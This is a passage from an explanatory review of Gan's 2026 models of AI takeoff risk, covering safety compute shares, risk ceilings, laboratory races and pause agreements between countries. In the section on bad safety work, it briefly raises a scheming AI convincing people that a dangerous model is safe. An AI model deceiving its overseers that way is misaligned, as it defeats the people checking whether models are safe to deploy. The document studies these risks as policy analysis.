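| 1% | 15,000 | 1.6 | 87% |
| 5% | 75,000 | 2.2 | 75% |
| 14.8% | 222,000 | 3.0 | 58% |
| 25% | 375,000 | 3.6 | 46% |
| 33% | 495,000 | 4.0 | 39% |

Raising the share of compute used for safety from Cotra's 0.1 percent to 5 percent supplies 50 times as much safety labor and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. The gain is modest because half of the usual learning happens without any safety compute. Going from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk by another 29 points. Even if a third of all compute goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe is still 39 percent if development continues at full speed, because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

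### Can a risk ceiling hold?

Gan asks whether safety research can be productive enough for a regulator to cap monthly risk while also limiting how far development falls behind. He allows the developer to reach each level of capability up to 12 months late, to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. His cap on risk is 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies.

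The calculation has four steps:

- With no safety knowledge, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times.
- With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months instead of eight.
- The 5.8 halvings therefore take at least 17.2 months.
- The developer has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.

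If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumed, no rule can satisfy both promises. Even at his assumed productivity, 17.2 months of safety work by all of the illustration's million researcher-equivalents comes to 1.4 million researcher-years, 19 times its original safety budget. By comparison, a full-speed takeoff with the usual 5 percent of labor spent on safety halves the danger only 2.2 times.

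This is a minimum, because a developer that put all its compute into safety for 30 months would never build the final model. Gan therefore proposes a plan he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. Its compute quadruples in that year, so repeating the path it would have followed at full speed then takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. It gives the other seven eighths to safety.

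Advancing at full pace brings back the danger from steps, which doubles the final hazard, so the developer needs one more halving. The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and at 0.69 it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any plan would work. Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumed, the developer would need only 7.5 months of learning and could keep 39 percent of its compute for customers while it caught up, and customers would lose about 4 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent.

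Learn-then-replay relies on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge lost its value over the period, the plan would fail even at the assumed productivity. Cotton-Barratt's reasons for expecting a peak suggest that some of the knowledge would lose its value, since people would encounter many of the hardest problems only after AI had passed human level.

A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. An industry that ran at exactly 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than with no regulation. Gan's plans do much better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling until the end. The AI Futures Project suggests raising the limit late in the period to allow for lower risk early on, which would make it more important to limit total risk as well.

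### Who should give up the compute

In his paper on allocation, Gan looks for the most efficient way to cut risk when regulators limit what customers lose. He sets the limit at 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety reaches that limit and lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If the developer can vary the share, the best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 percent by month 15. That lowers the risk to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the version with a lower initial risk.

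Early safety work does well in the model because it protects against nearly all the danger still to come. Customers also lose little from it, because the developer has few chips and weak models at that stage.

Safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new levels of capability. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the final milestone by about three days, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up. Safety compute from this source therefore reduces danger by about 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research finishes.

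Gan finds that the second cost usually determines where the compute for extra safety work should come from. If customers could use more than about 64 percent of the developer's compute after the takeoff, the compute for safety should come only from customers. If they could use less, some should come from capability research too.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. At most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the other 73 percent isn't all research, so research's share could be below 64 percent. His result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers. He assumes square-root returns, but estimates of demand for AI text suggest that the value falls faster,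 which would strengthen the case for taking compute from research.

### A growing workforce that adds nothing

Gan states that safety knowledge in his model depends on the share of compute given to safety. A developer that gives safety 5 percent learns equally fast on the first day and 18 months later, when it has eight times as much compute. It would also learn equally fast with 100,000 AI researchers or 100 million. Uncertainty about how many tokens a researcher's work takes changes the size of the workforce a hundredfold, but it therefore doesn't affect his answer.

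This is partly reasonable, since only the shares matter if reaching superintelligence takes a fixed number of researcher-years. But Gan fixes the length of the period separately, and a developer with eight times as many AI researchers should learn at least somewhat faster.

Suppose the half of learning that needs compute also grew with the square root of the developer's total compute. If the danger of each model stayed the same, 18 months at a 5 percent share would then halve the danger 3.1 times instead of 2.2. The minimum productivity for keeping both promises would fall from 0.57 to about 0.24 of the assumed value. These figures don't include the workforce growth that comes from AIs getting cheaper to run.

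The assumption also affects when to pause. Counting labor alone favors a late pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause with the capability share moved to safety works best if it starts on the first day, which lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A pause that starts after about month 17 makes things worse, because the developer then stays with a dangerous model in use and has little danger left to prevent.

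When Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and that half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9. The case for waiting would probably be stronger if his model also counted the growing workforce. A regulator enforcing a monthly limit on risk could still have to order the pause earlier or later than the date that minimizes total risk, because a pause can't undo a month that already exceeded the limit.

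### Bad work, and danger after the last milestone

Gan's model allows for research that arrives slowly or loses its value, but not for research that is wrong or that people can't trust. In the model, every month of safety research lowers the danger, whether or not anyone can check the results. If human reviewers already had as much AI research as they could handle at a 5 percent share, raising the share to 25 percent would add 300,000 researcher-years to the illustration, but the risk would stay at 75 percent instead of falling to 46. A scheming AI could do more harm than that by convincing people that a dangerous model was safe.

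Across 13 versions of how safety research might work, a regulator who had to choose constant shares in advance would lose at most 0.3 percentage points by not knowing which version was true, provided that safety work didn't also speed up capabilities. If it might, that loss could rise to about 6 points at the main service limit. The second case is more realistic, because much research advances both safety and capabilities.

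The assumption that the danger ends at top-expert-dominating AI matters more. It is based on the idea that an AI at that level, if people still control it, could help align its successors. Cotton-Barratt would expect the worst danger to begin around that level. When Gan lets the danger continue past the final milestone, the risk under the customer-funded rule is above 99 percent instead of 58 percent.

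### Laboratories that race

In these calculations, one regulator sets the shares and one developer follows them. Gan (2026) instead models three laboratories that each choose their own speed while competing for commercial leadership, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

The laboratories race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximized their combined payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4 percent. That 51-month delay is far longer than the 12 months in which China might catch up, so the rule would probably need China's agreement.

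Each laboratory ignores the losses that its speed imposes on the other two, but this explains only a little of the speed. A laboratory that ignored those losses and merely preferred earlier profits would accept a month's delay if it reduced H by 0.0075. At the speed in the model, a month's delay would reduce H by 0.083, yet no laboratory slows down. Gan attributes the rest to the prize for finishing first, and he sets the incentive it creates high enough to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result.

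Requiring every laboratory to give 25 percent of its compute to safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. In the table above, the risk was 46 percent for a single obedient developer giving the same share. The difference is probably because laboratories race harder when they have less to fear.

A laboratory that slows down on its own also achieves much less than a rule that applies to every laboratory, because its rivals slow down only partially. Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it lets each laboratory choose its own speed.

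In one version of the model, the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. If they all published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created. In practice, publication would be delayed, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read the published ones.

### Agreements that run out of time

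In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. In the example, the follower starts six months behind, and about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Compute keeps growing while both countries pause, so a country that secretly resumed research could close the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement for at least one of the countries, and the model no longer supports voluntary cooperation.

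Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries commit to matching amounts of safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Safety work during the pause therefore makes cheating less attractive, in addition to producing knowledge.

None of these periods is as long as the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. That scenario limits the growth of AI labor, which should lengthen these periods because the model's compute doubles twice a year. The dates also depend on Gan's assumptions about what each country would gain or lose, so they show the direction of the effect better than its timing.

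Which domestic rules look safest also depends on what the trailing country does. If it keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling or a lag on the models used for AI research lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up while having very capable AI but less safety knowledge. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, and in Gan's example they don't have this effect.
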